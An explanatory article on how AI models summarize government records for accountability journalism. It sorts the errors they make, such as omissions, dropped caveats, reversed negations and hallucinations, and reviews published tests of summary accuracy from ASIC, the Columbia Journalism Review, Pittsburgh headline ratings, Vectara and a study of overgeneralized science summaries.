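# AI summaries of government records in accountability journalism: omissions, reversed negations and how to catch them

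## How a model summarizes a public record, and how the summary goes wrong

Accountability journalism is news reporting that makes people with power answer for how they use it. Much of it relies on government records such as meeting minutes and transcripts, audits, contracts, lists of grants, and batches of files that agencies release under public-records laws or by court order. Reporters and watchdog groups now give many of these records to large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for summaries, which saves a great deal of reading. But some summaries leave out a condition, report a decision as its opposite, or contain a claim with no basis in the record, and a reporter who works from the summary alone can publish the mistake.

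Shrinking newsrooms explain most of the appeal of AI summaries. Leonard Downie and Michael Schudson argued in 2009 that accountability reporting needs substantial resources and that the market would no longer supply enough of them (report summarized in CJR's *Executive Summary*, 2009). According to Fortune (2025), American newspapers employed about 365,000 people in 2005 and about 92,000 twenty years later. Fortune also put the number of working journalists in the country at nearly 42,000, with 29% of them at newspapers. Silva and Wintemute's *Government Organization Summary Report* (2026) counted 91,438 local governments in the United States in 2025, which is more than two for every journalist and more than seven for every newspaper journalist. One regional paper in southern Illinois has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined, according to Local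 News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026).

A single record can also take days to read properly. The New York City Council's hearing on the risks of artificial intelligence on 5 October 2026 lasted ten hours and eight minutes and had 106 speakers. The transcript in *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a free collection from the civic-technology group BetaNYC, is 527 kilobytes of plain text, and 45 council documents accompany it.

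Michigan Radio built a searchable database of transcripts from council videos across its state so that its staff could spend less time attending meetings, an example that *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* discusses critically. The Toronto Star used AI to analyze more than 4,000 municipal decisions, according to Newsroom America's *Toronto Star Used AI to Analyse 4,000 Municipal Decisions* (2026). It found that only 2% of the decisions Ontario's mayors had issued under their new powers related directly to housing, the problem those powers were supposed to solve, according to HR Reporter's *Ontario's strong-mayor powers used predominantly for hiring and firing*. City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, has more than 15,000 sets of notes from public meetings, taken by residents it pays through its Documenters program. Its staff use a model to draft background briefings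 from these notes, and human editors then revise the drafts, as City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) explains.

### An invented vote

A short example makes the possible errors easier to follow. The board, the company and the figures below are invented.

> The board voted 4–3 not to renew the meter-reading contract with Harlan Services, which ends on 30 June, unless the company files an independent audit by 1 June. Staff estimate that changing vendors would cost $180,000, excluding legal fees.

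Before a model summarizes this text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. An English token averages about four characters, so the invented item comes to roughly 60 tokens. The software then puts the reporter's instruction and as much of the record as it accepts into the context window, which is the text the model can process at once.

The model uses everything in its context window to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a summary made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is the product of P(wₜ | instruction, record, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) over every position t. Many current models write out some working before the summary, and they produce this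 working in the same way.

No step in this loop compares a finished sentence with the record. Summaries are often faithful because training has made faithful continuations likely. The loop also explains why wrong summaries read smoothly. After "The board voted 4–3", both "to renew" and "not to renew" are ordinary English, and only the record's effect on their probabilities distinguishes them.

### Where facts get lost

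For many meetings, information is lost before the language model receives anything. The first record is audio, which speech recognition software turns into a transcript. Engineers usually grade that software by word error rate, which is the number of words it replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken. This measure gives every word the same weight. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) acknowledges that a missing filler word does little harm, while a missing negation may change the meaning.

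*SITAR* (2026), which proposes a different measure, compares two transcription errors. Deleting a single "not" from a 19-word message about a meeting reverses whether someone will attend, while deleting a different "not" from a similar message reverses only whether the person is free for lunch. The word error rate is about 5% in both cases. BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, was very slightly higher for the transcript with the attendance error.

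Errors of this kind are hard to spot by reading. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), just over a quarter of all substituted words changed the meaning but left a sensible sentence that a listener could plausibly have heard. One example turned "I didn't know that" into "I don't know that", which in testimony would change an official's past ignorance into present ignorance. Most of the substitutions that changed the meaning produced nonsense, which a reader would notice. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a classification of failures in dictation software, adds other errors, including text written for a clip with no speech in it, and audio that the application never sends to the recognizer.

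Suppose the chair of the invented board reads the motion aloud and the speech recognizer misses the "not", so the transcript shows the board renewing the contract. A model that summarizes the transcript accurately will repeat the error, and a reporter who checks the summary against the transcript will find that they agree. To catch the error, the reporter would have to check the recording or the signed minutes. This is an example of what City Bureau calls "auto-generated summaries of auto-generated transcripts", its phrase for much of the AI in journalism.

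A record may also be too long for the product, which then passes only part of it to the model. ChatGPT accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens. But according to OpenAI's help page on file uploads, the Enterprise version puts only the first 110,000 tokens of a longer document into the model's context and sends the rest to a search index. At four characters per token, the New York hearing comes to around 130,000 tokens, so roughly the last hour and a half would be reachable only by search. Search works well when a reporter asks about a named contract, but a request to "summarize the hearing" contains very little for it to match.

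Records uploaded together share the same allowance. Half of it is divided evenly among the documents, and the other half in proportion to how much of each remains. If a reporter uploaded eleven sets of minutes of 20,000 tokens each, the model would receive 5,000 tokens from each set in the first round and 5,000 in the second, or half of each set.

Other products cut text differently. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes a setting that breaks the files into chunks, ranks them by relevance, and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a capacity of up to 1 million tokens, depending on the model, which would hold the whole New York hearing more than seven times. According to the same page, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot, so a model may not use a record evenly even if it all fits. In long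 conversations, Anthropic's Claude can also replace earlier messages with a summary when space runs short. After an afternoon of questions about a contract, a reporter may be getting answers based partly on that summary. Companies change these settings often, so a newsroom has to look them up for the product and plan it pays for.

Even with the full text, a model has to choose what to include in a summary. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared the issues a language model listed for California council meetings with those listed by research assistants. Across three of the meetings, in Compton, Paramount and Riverside, the assistants found 63 issues and the model matched 44. Of the 19 it missed, 14 were from Compton. The model was good at the substantive debates, and its vote tallies were highly accurate. It tended to leave out or merge routine business: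 approvals of payments, announcements about closed sessions, and consent calendars, which are lists of items that a council passes in one vote without discussion.

That loss is tolerable in a study of public debate but much less so for a reporter, because a council can approve a questionable contract as one line on a consent calendar, and the lack of discussion may be part of the story. Human shortcuts carry a similar risk. *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* objects that Michigan Radio's keyword alerts limit scrutiny to meetings where reporters already expect news, and that someone in the room might have noticed an item the alerts would miss.

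Rewording is the last step at which meaning can be lost. The model has to reduce a 5,000-word record to 50 words, and the shorter wording can be firmer than the original. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in summaries of conversations, lists exaggeration and turning a question into a statement among the ways a summary changes meaning. For example, if a council member asks "Are we cutting the library budget?", the summary can report that the member announced a cut.

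People make these errors too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared clinicians' reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 notes had at least one material discrepancy. Missing facts were the most common type in the one collection they broke down by type. Some notes also made tentative statements definite, such as one that recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. So a newsroom that compares AI summaries with its own staff's notes should not assume that the notes are right.

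### Five errors and the stories they produce

The table takes the invented record and gets it wrong in five ways.

| Error | What goes wrong | Faulty summary | False story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A fact that matters to the reader is in the record but missing from the summary. | "The board voted not to renew Harlan's contract unless the company files an independent audit by 1 June." | The board appears united, and nobody calls the three members who voted against the motion. |
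| Dropped caveat | An omission removes a limit, condition, exception or doubt, so the remaining claim is too strong. | "The board voted 4–3 not to renew Harlan's contract." | "Board drops Harlan", about a company that may still keep its contract. |
| Negation error | The summary reverses a statement in the record, or loses a "not". | "The board voted 4–3 to renew Harlan's contract, with an audit due by 1 June." | "Board keeps Harlan", although the contract will lapse if the company does nothing. |
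| Status error | The summary misstates how far a matter has got. | "The board is weighing whether to end Harlan's contract." | Residents learn that they can still speak before a vote that has already taken place. |
| Unsupported addition | The summary contains a statement that the record does not, often known as a hallucination. | "After complaints about billing errors, the board voted 4–3 not to renew Harlan's contract unless it files an audit by 1 June." | A billing scandal without evidence, and perhaps a libel claim from Harlan. |

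A dropped caveat is a kind of omission, but it deserves its own name because it makes the remaining sentence inaccurate. Leaving out the 4–3 split only removes detail from the story, whereas leaving out the audit makes the headline "The board voted 4–3 not to renew Harlan's contract" wrong, even though every word of it appears in the minutes. Similarly, "Changing vendors would cost $180,000" uses the staff's own figure but understates the total cost.

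The wording "not … unless" is also easy to get wrong in paraphrase. The motion makes the audit a requirement for renewal, so "the board will renew only if Harlan files an audit" is a fair restatement. Without "only", the sentence would mean that filing the audit guarantees renewal, which the board did not promise. A careful reporter would ask the clerk what happens if the audit arrives on time but is damning. Language models are known to handle negation poorly, and researchers have measured this weakness in clinical notes and on benchmarks.

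Status errors are perhaps the least noticeable of the five. Phrases such as "is considering" and "discussed" sound cautious, so an editor looking for overstatement will probably let them through.

Research on summarization classifies these errors differently. Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, used an established list of error types in their instructions to a model that corrects summaries. A predicate error gets the action wrong, which would include "renew" for "not renew" and most status errors. An entity error attaches the action to the wrong person or thing, and a circumstance error gets a detail such as the date or place wrong. An out-of-article error is an unsupported addition. A discourse link error misstates how two statements connect, for instance by making one event the cause of another. The list does not include omission.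 The researchers were measuring faithfulness, meaning whether what the summary says is consistent with its source, and a summary with no false statements can be faithful even if it leaves out the vote.

### Coverage and support rate

Because a summary can fail in both directions, it needs two numbers. The support rate is the share of the summary's claims that the record bears out. Coverage is the share of the record's important facts that appear correctly in the summary. (Researchers often use the terms precision and recall for the same pair of ideas.)

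A reporter on the Harlan story might count eight important facts in the invented record: the company and its service, the decision not to renew, the 4–3 margin, the audit exception, the 1 June deadline, the contract's end date, the $180,000 estimate, and the exclusion of legal fees. Suppose the model returns this:

> The board voted 4–3 not to renew Harlan Services' meter-reading contract, which ends on 30 June. Changing vendors would cost an estimated $180,000. Members criticized the company's billing.

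The summary makes six claims: the company and its service, the decision, the margin, the end date, the estimate and the criticism about billing. The record supports the first five but doesn't mention billing, so the support rate is 5/6, or 83%. Those five claims cover five of the eight facts, so coverage is 5/8, or 63%. The summary omits the audit exception, the deadline and the legal fees, each of which limits something it includes.

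That calculation is lenient, because it counts "voted not to renew" as a supported claim when the board voted not to renew *unless* something happened. A stricter scorer would mark that claim wrong for omitting the condition, and the $180,000 wrong for omitting its exclusion. The support rate would then fall to 3/6, or 50%, and coverage to 3/8, or 38%, for the same summary. Published figures for summary accuracy depend on choices like this one, and two studies can report very different figures because only one of them counts claims with missing caveats as correct.

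A summary can easily score well on either support rate or coverage alone. The summary "The vote was 4–3" has a support rate of 100% but covers only one fact in eight. If a vendor advertises only how rarely its product invents things, a newsroom can't tell how much the summaries leave out. In tests on council transcripts, even long summaries kept only about half the facts.

### Why a reader cannot see an omission

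The two numbers also differ in how much a reporter can guess about them from the summary alone. The billing criticism in the example appears in the summary, so a reporter who finds it surprising can search the minutes for "billing" or phone a board member. The summary gives no sign of the audit exception. Its sentence about the vote is grammatical and complete, and the precise tally makes it look careful. Fox and colleagues write that an omission "leaves no text to point at". They were explaining why AI models that check other models' summaries do badly on missing facts, but the explanation also fits a human reader who has only the summary.

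Experience helps a little in catching omissions. Someone who has covered councils for years will notice if a summary of a vote gives no margin, because every record of a vote includes one. But they won't know to look for an unusual condition that the summary left out, even though it is often the newsworthy part.

Omission also depends on a judgment about what matters, and these judgments are unreliable. When Fox and colleagues had two advanced models grade the importance of the same medical details, the models' agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.662, although for a different pair of models and a larger set of details. The rubric probably accounts for most of the improvement, which suggests that a newsroom can get much more consistent results by writing down what counts as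 important before running a summary.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) took a different approach with patient records, where evaluations now find that omission is the most common failure of AI summaries. They trained a system on summaries clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, to learn which sentences clinicians tend to keep. The system flags such sentences when an AI summary omits them. Doctors who discharge patients want broadly similar things from a record, but reporters often want different things from one another, and a system trained on a newspaper's past council coverage would learn to ignore the kinds of information the paper had always left out.

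With the Harlan contract, a reporter investigating the water bill might consider three facts important: the estimate, the legal fees it excludes, and the date by which a new vendor must be in place. The faulty three-sentence summary above includes two of them, so its coverage is 67%. A reporter asking whether Harlan can still keep the contract also needs three facts: the decision, the audit exception and the deadline. The same summary gives only the decision, so its coverage for that reporter is at best 33%.

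## Tests on council transcripts and inquiry submissions

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, compared AI and human summaries of public documents in 2024. It hired Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to run the trial between 15 January and 16 February, according to interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good*. The sample was only five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

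Amazon's team tried several models and chose the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta had released the previous July. The prompt asked for summaries that picked out mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, with context and page references. Johnson (2024) reports in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI* that ASIC staff did the same task with the same instructions. Five ASIC employees then scored both sets without knowing that a model had written any of them. When they found out, three said they had suspected it, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

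Staff scored 61 points out of a possible 75, and the AI scored 35. *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* (Wright, 2024) lists the scores for three of the criteria, and subtracting them from the totals gives the combined scores for the rest.

| What the assessors scored | Staff | Llama 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and consistency | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Mentions of ASIC, with brief context | 15 | 5 | 15 |
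| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Everything else | 26 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 35 | 75 |

The model's summaries were nearly as coherent as the staff's, so anyone judging by the prose would have expected similar scores overall. The model fell furthest behind on identifying mentions of ASIC, which accounts for ten of the 26 points between them. That criterion is also the trial's closest equivalent to a test of coverage, since a submission either mentions the regulator or doesn't. The staff's summaries were an imperfect standard, earning barely half marks for identifying recommendations on conflicts of interest.

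The assessors' comments, quoted by interest.co.nz, describe several of the errors in the Harlan example. The model missed much of one submission's commentary on ASIC, including material under the heading "corporate regulator". It added analysis that was not in another document, whereas the human summary noted that the document had no references to ASIC. It also listed recommendations from an attachment as the submission's own. One summary opened with a real but minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the submission or the inquiry. A reporter working from that summary would have led with the wrong story.

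ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee in May 2024 that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". But according to Amazon's draft report, which became public that September, some summaries did contain misleading information. The assessors generally agreed that the summaries could create more work than they saved, because someone would have to check them or because the original submission was clearer.

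These results no longer measure what models can do. Llama 2 could take in about 4,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 16,000 characters, so a long submission would not have fit in one piece. The team spent only one week tuning the model and its prompts. ASIC told the Senate committee in *Inquiry into the uptake of AI technologies in Australia* (2024) that the results were specific to one model, certain prompts and one use, and "should not be extrapolated more widely". interest.co.nz tried a newer Meta model, Llama 3.1, on its own article about the trial. The model got most of it right but described Llama 2 as Amazon's.

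### Four chatbots and three local governments

The next test used the kind of record that local reporters deal with every week. Hilke Schellmann, an investigative reporter who teaches at New York University, ran it with colleagues there, a research lab at the University of Virginia and MuckRock, a nonprofit that helps people obtain public records. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results as *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025).

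Schellmann complained that journalists choose AI tools by "vibe checks", playing with a product until it feels useful. Jeremy Merrill, a *Washington Post* journalist who used to spot-check tools this way, told Schellmann that it didn't establish how accurate a tool was: "Is it 60 percent accurate? Seventy? Ninety-five?"

The team took transcripts and minutes of government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia; Cleveland; and Long Beach, New York. It gave them to four products:

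- ChatGPT-4o, on a plan costing $200 a month
- Claude Opus 4, at $100 a month
- Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a free trial

Each product received six prompts per meeting, three for short summaries of about 200 words and three for long summaries of about 500 words. The simplest short-summary prompt read "Give me a short summary of this document." The second specified 200 words, plain language and the key details. The third contained six questions, including who spoke and which items the members approved or denied. The long-summary prompts followed the same pattern.

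Chatbots often answer the same prompt differently, so the team ran every prompt five times on every product, producing 120 AI summaries for each meeting. Short and long summaries written by people served as the benchmark. The team judged the AI summaries on clarity, how much information they kept, factual accuracy, hallucinations, consistency between runs, and ease of use.

Short summaries from every product except Gemini beat the human ones, with more facts and almost no hallucinations. The long summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions and had more hallucinations than the short ones. ChatGPT-4o was the most reliable of the four products, consistently inventing or misstating less than 1% of facts. CJR recommended using the tools for short summaries, and using long summaries only for background research, not for publication.

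Contrary to common advice about prompting, the bare request for a short summary earned higher accuracy ratings overall than the more detailed prompts. CJR suggests that the detailed prompts may have done worse because they combined specific demands with a word limit. A model that has to answer six questions in 200 words must keep each answer very short, and it tends to drop conditions and exceptions to do so.

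Amazon reported the opposite result from the Australian trial, where generic prompts produced worse summaries than targeted ones. The two findings are probably compatible because the tasks differed. ASIC wanted particular information from each submission, and a model can't infer from a request to "summarize" that mentions of ASIC matter. Schellmann's team was grading a general account of a meeting. So a plain prompt seems reasonable for an overview, but naming the contract seems better when a reporter cares about only one. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the two tests used different models and scoring.

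A person took three to four hours to write each long summary, while a chatbot took about a minute. But a newsroom that follows CJR's advice to verify the facts also has to spend time checking the summary. Looking up two dozen claims in a transcript is quick, but finding out what the summary left out requires reading the transcript, which uses up most of the time saved.

### How a summary can be 99% accurate and half empty

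An AI summary can have an error rate below 1% and still lose half the facts, because the two figures are fractions of different totals. The error rate is the share of facts in the AI summary that are wrong, so it is close to 100% minus the support rate. The loss figure is based on a form of coverage, the share of facts in the human summary that also appear in the AI summary. If the AI summary leaves out a fact that the human one includes, coverage falls, but the omission doesn't count as an error.

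Suppose a person's 500-word summary contains 40 facts and a chatbot's contains 24. Twenty of the chatbot's facts are also in the person's summary, and the other four are true details that the person left out. The chatbot's summary contains no errors, but its coverage is 20/40, or 50%. If the chatbot makes 120 claims over five runs and one is false, its error rate is 0.8%.

A reporter who summarizes one meeting a week this way would get about a dozen wrong facts a year at an error rate of 1%. The summaries would also leave out 20 facts a week, or about a thousand a year. Most of those omissions wouldn't matter, but a reporter who checks only what the summaries contain would find the errors and miss every omission, including any that did matter.

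The two published figures also don't cover exactly the same summaries. The 1% error rate is for ChatGPT-4o, the best of the four products, while CJR found that long AI summaries in general lost half the facts. As with the Harlan summary, the error rate depends on whether the scorer marks a claim that has lost its condition as correct. CJR gives no rule for such cases, so its 1% may or may not include dropped caveats.

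The success of the short summaries also needs careful interpretation, because the benchmark changed along with the length. The team compared short AI summaries with short human ones, which also leave out most of a three-hour meeting. Suppose the person's 200-word version of the meeting above has 15 facts and the chatbot's has 18. The chatbot scores higher, but it covers at most 45% of the 40 facts in the long human summary, less than the "bad" long AI summary did. Short summaries are the safer choice for accuracy because they contained fewer hallucinations, but a reporter who relies on them can still miss something.

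The models may have fallen behind people on the longer summaries because they used the extra 300 words to say more about the main items, while the people, who had spent hours on the record, added new ones. That would match the California comparison, in which a model found the substantive debates but tended to skip or merge routine business. CJR's figures don't break down the missing facts by type, so they can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

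Using a human summary as the standard is also debatable, because two experienced reporters who summarize the same meeting in 500 words will not choose the same 40 facts. A chatbot's score of 50% is very poor if a second person would have matched 90% of the first person's facts, but not far behind a colleague's if that person would have matched 60%. The published results include no such comparison between people. Even without one, they are worrying for a reporter deciding whether to read the record, because the models left out many things that someone who had studied the meeting thought worth including.

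CJR found that ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 kept their facts accurate and consistent from test to test. But a model can also omit the same consent item every time, so a reporter who reruns a prompt and gets the same answer has learned little about what is missing.

The sample covered three local governments, and the models are old. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the article appeared, and Anthropic and Google have replaced their models since. The figure of one half therefore applies to mid-2025 products, and newer ones may well keep more.

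### Choosing headlines in Pittsburgh

David Xia and Chris Maury's 2026 audit of city council headlines was much more favourable, finding that models equalled or beat a professional standard. Xia's earlier poster from the project, *LLMs for Extracting Agenda Items from City Council Meetings*, explains how the comparison worked.

The human benchmark came from InformUp, a nonprofit that reviews Pittsburgh's council meetings each week, picks the most important topics, and publishes headlines and summaries for them. InformUp had a practical interest in automating this work, and Maury, one of Xia's two mentors at Carnegie Mellon University, also works with the nonprofit.

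Xia used material from four weeks of meetings in April 2025. For each agenda item, people matched the legislation with the relevant part of the transcript and combined the two into one segment. About 30 segments a week were relevant, and five of those already had a headline by an InformUp writer. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini each wrote a headline for every segment.

Xia recruited members of the public as raters through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. About 100 took part each week. Each saw 20 random pairs of headlines and picked the headline in each pair that provoked the stronger opinion or emotional reaction, which gave about 2,000 choices a week, or 8,000 over the month.

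Xia turned these choices into a ranking with TrueSkill, a method Microsoft researchers designed to rank players of online games. Every headline has an estimated strength and a margin of uncertainty. When one headline beats another, its estimate rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger when the result is surprising. After enough pairings, the method can rank headlines that no rater saw side by side.

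Gemini and Claude wrote headlines that provoked stronger reactions than the professional's, while GPT-4.1 Mini's headlines provoked weaker reactions than those two models' did. Xia also asked each model to choose topics by comparing the week's topics in pairs, and took its top five as its selection. Compared with the professional, Gemini and Claude selected more of the topics that drew the strongest reactions from the raters, but their lead was smaller than it was for headlines.

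The Pittsburgh result is compatible with the poor long summaries in CJR's test because the tasks were different. Under the Pittsburgh scoring, a model that picks the five liveliest topics out of 30 gets full credit, even though it ignores the other 25. The models also had help that a reporter with a raw transcript doesn't get. People had already found the agenda items, attached the legislation to each one, and decided which segments were relevant, so the models could not miss an item in the middle of a long record.

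A more serious problem is that the raters judged which headline stirred them, with no record to check it against. "Board drops Harlan" would probably beat "Board to end Harlan contract unless company files audit", although only the second is accurate. Dropping a caveat usually makes a headline stronger, so this kind of contest could reward the error an editor most needs to catch. The poster reports no check of whether the winning headlines were accurate.

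Xia's measure of topic choice has a further weakness. Most topics had no professional headline, so their place in the public's ranking depended entirely on model-written headlines. If the models wrote dull headlines for a dull but important contract, it would rank low, and the professional who chose it would score lower. The professional may also have been choosing by a different standard. Xia asked about strong reactions because InformUp's main aim is civic engagement. But InformUp's writers pursue that aim by picking the three most important topics, and a strong reaction is only a rough measure of importance.

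The Pittsburgh result supports newsrooms using a model to suggest items that might interest readers, provided that someone checks the wording. It is not evidence that the items the model did not suggest are unimportant.

### Faithfulness scores for newer models

Large automatic benchmarks test newer models than Schellmann or Xia did, but on shorter documents. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs one of the best-known rankings. It relaunched the ranking in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, finance and politics. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a computer chip.

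A model receives each article with instructions to summarize it in no more than a fifth of its original length, using only the information in the passage and inferring nothing. Vectara's detection program then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

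At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles than for simple ones and generally rose with length.

These figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT-4o's much lower error rate of under 1%, because CJR counted wrong facts and Vectara counts bad summaries. If a summary contains 20 facts and each independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.993²⁰, or about 87%. So about 13% of such summaries would contain at least one wrong fact.

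The ban on inference may partly explain why the more capable models did worse, since a model that works through a passage and states a correct conclusion may fail the test for adding it. A reporter might welcome that conclusion, or might print it as something the council said. The ranking is still a reason not to assume that a stronger model writes more faithful summaries. The relaunch results stop at Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't cover the models released during 2026.

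Vectara's test also doesn't measure omissions, because its rate goes up only when a summary contains something the article doesn't support. Its articles are shorter than some government records: the ten-hour New York hearing on AI comes to around 130,000 tokens, four times as long as the longest article in the set.

Some automatic graders ignore omissions by design. Fox and colleagues published the full instructions that their production system gives a model for checking AI-written clinical notes. Under those instructions, the model should not count it as a mistake when a note leaves out something from the consultation. A rule like this is sensible because every summary leaves things out, and a grader that flagged every omission would be useless. The researchers also tested a version that instructed the grader to flag clinically significant omissions, which they listed as findings, diagnoses,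 medications, allergies, warning signs and safety advice. A version for council records might list votes, dollar amounts, conditions, deadlines and recusals.

Summaries of political debates need a different test, because a summary can get every fact right and still misrepresent who argued what. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes five measures of faithfulness based on the arguments in a debate, and tries them on AI summaries of European Parliament debates. It is a proof of concept and doesn't yet offer a score that an editor could use to choose a product.

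A newsroom can roughly estimate its current model's coverage by repeating part of Schellmann's test. Someone summarizes a meeting by hand, which takes three or four hours, and lists the facts in the summary. The model then summarizes the same record five times, and a colleague counts how many of the listed facts appear correctly in each version. If a second reporter summarizes the meeting without seeing the first summary, the newsroom can also see how far two of its own reporters agree, a comparison missing from CJR's results.

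## Dropped caveats in summaries of research

The tests on council transcripts did not count dropped caveats separately from other errors. The largest count so far is in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to make broad claims.

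The originals included 200 research paper abstracts. Half came from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature*. Some of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles. The researchers started with models that were popular in January 2024 and added newer ones in March 2025.

Two coders labeled every original and every summary either "restricted" or "generalized". A text counted as generalized if it made even one broad claim about the results. As a check, Peters and Chin-Yee had a third person label 100 texts without knowing who or what had written them, and agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95 on Cohen's kappa). A generalized summary of a restricted original counted as an overgeneralization. The coders did not judge whether the broader claim was true.

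### Three ways to lose a limit

The study counted three kinds of shift. These examples come from its data.

| Shift | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| A limited claim becomes general | The diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" (Llama 3.3) |
| Past tense becomes present | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions", a kind of extra heartbeat | Coffee "does not significantly increase the occurrence of premature atrial contractions" (ChatGPT-3.5) |
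| A description becomes advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "government communicators should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2) |

Linguists use the term "generic" for a present-tense statement about a whole category, with no "some", "most" or percentage to limit it. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. The present tense matters to the researchers because "did not result in" describes one group of coffee drinkers at one time, while "does not increase" sounds like a fact about coffee. Advice goes further than a generic, and scientists may have avoided giving it because their evidence was too weak.

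The study's main counts of overgeneralized summaries depend largely on the change of tense. For the four oldest models, Peters and Chin-Yee published separate figures for each kind of shift, for eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, since a generic is always in the present tense. New advice appeared in at most 5% of these summaries.

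The headline counts therefore include some tense changes that may be harmless and miss some summaries that dropped a real limit. Given a plain request for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo turned a limited claim into a generic one in 51 of 200 summaries, but only 41 counted as overgeneralized. In at least ten cases, the abstract already contained another broad claim, so the summary was not counted even though it had lost a limit.

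### Results by model

The medical abstracts allow the widest comparison. Of the 100 originals, 20 contained a generalized claim. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one.

| Model | Plain prompt | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
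| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

News reports often quoted the study's highest figure, 73%, which is the difference between Llama 3.3's 93 and the originals' 20. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* calls such summaries "inaccurate", which goes beyond what the coders measured.

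Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence is strongest for Claude 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many generalized summaries as there were generalized abstracts, and only one fewer than ChatGPT-4.5. ChatGPT-4.5 did differ significantly from the originals, but both models were close to the statistical cutoff.

Some summaries narrowed a broad claim instead. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o did this three times and overgeneralized 48 times. There were fewer chances to narrow a claim, because only 20 abstracts were broad. But ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the restricted abstracts and narrowed 15% of the broad ones, so careless rewording in both directions can't explain the whole pattern.

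### What "nearly five times" means

For the study's most quoted result, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 600 AI summaries of the 100 full articles with expert-written summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The odds ratio was 4.85, which Utrecht University reported as chatbots being "nearly five times as likely" to generalize.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If 20 summaries in 100 contain a broad claim, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 4.85, the other group's odds are 1.21, or about 55 summaries in 100, which is less than three times as many. If the first group has 50 in 100, the same odds ratio gives 83 in the other, which is only 1.7 times as many. An odds ratio is close to "times as likely" only when the event is rare.

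With the plain prompt, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries contained generalized claims, about 4.5 times as many as the 20 of 100 medical abstracts that did. The study describes the model's summaries as 39 times more likely than abstracts to contain such claims, but because 20 abstracts already had one, no model could have produced more than five times as many.

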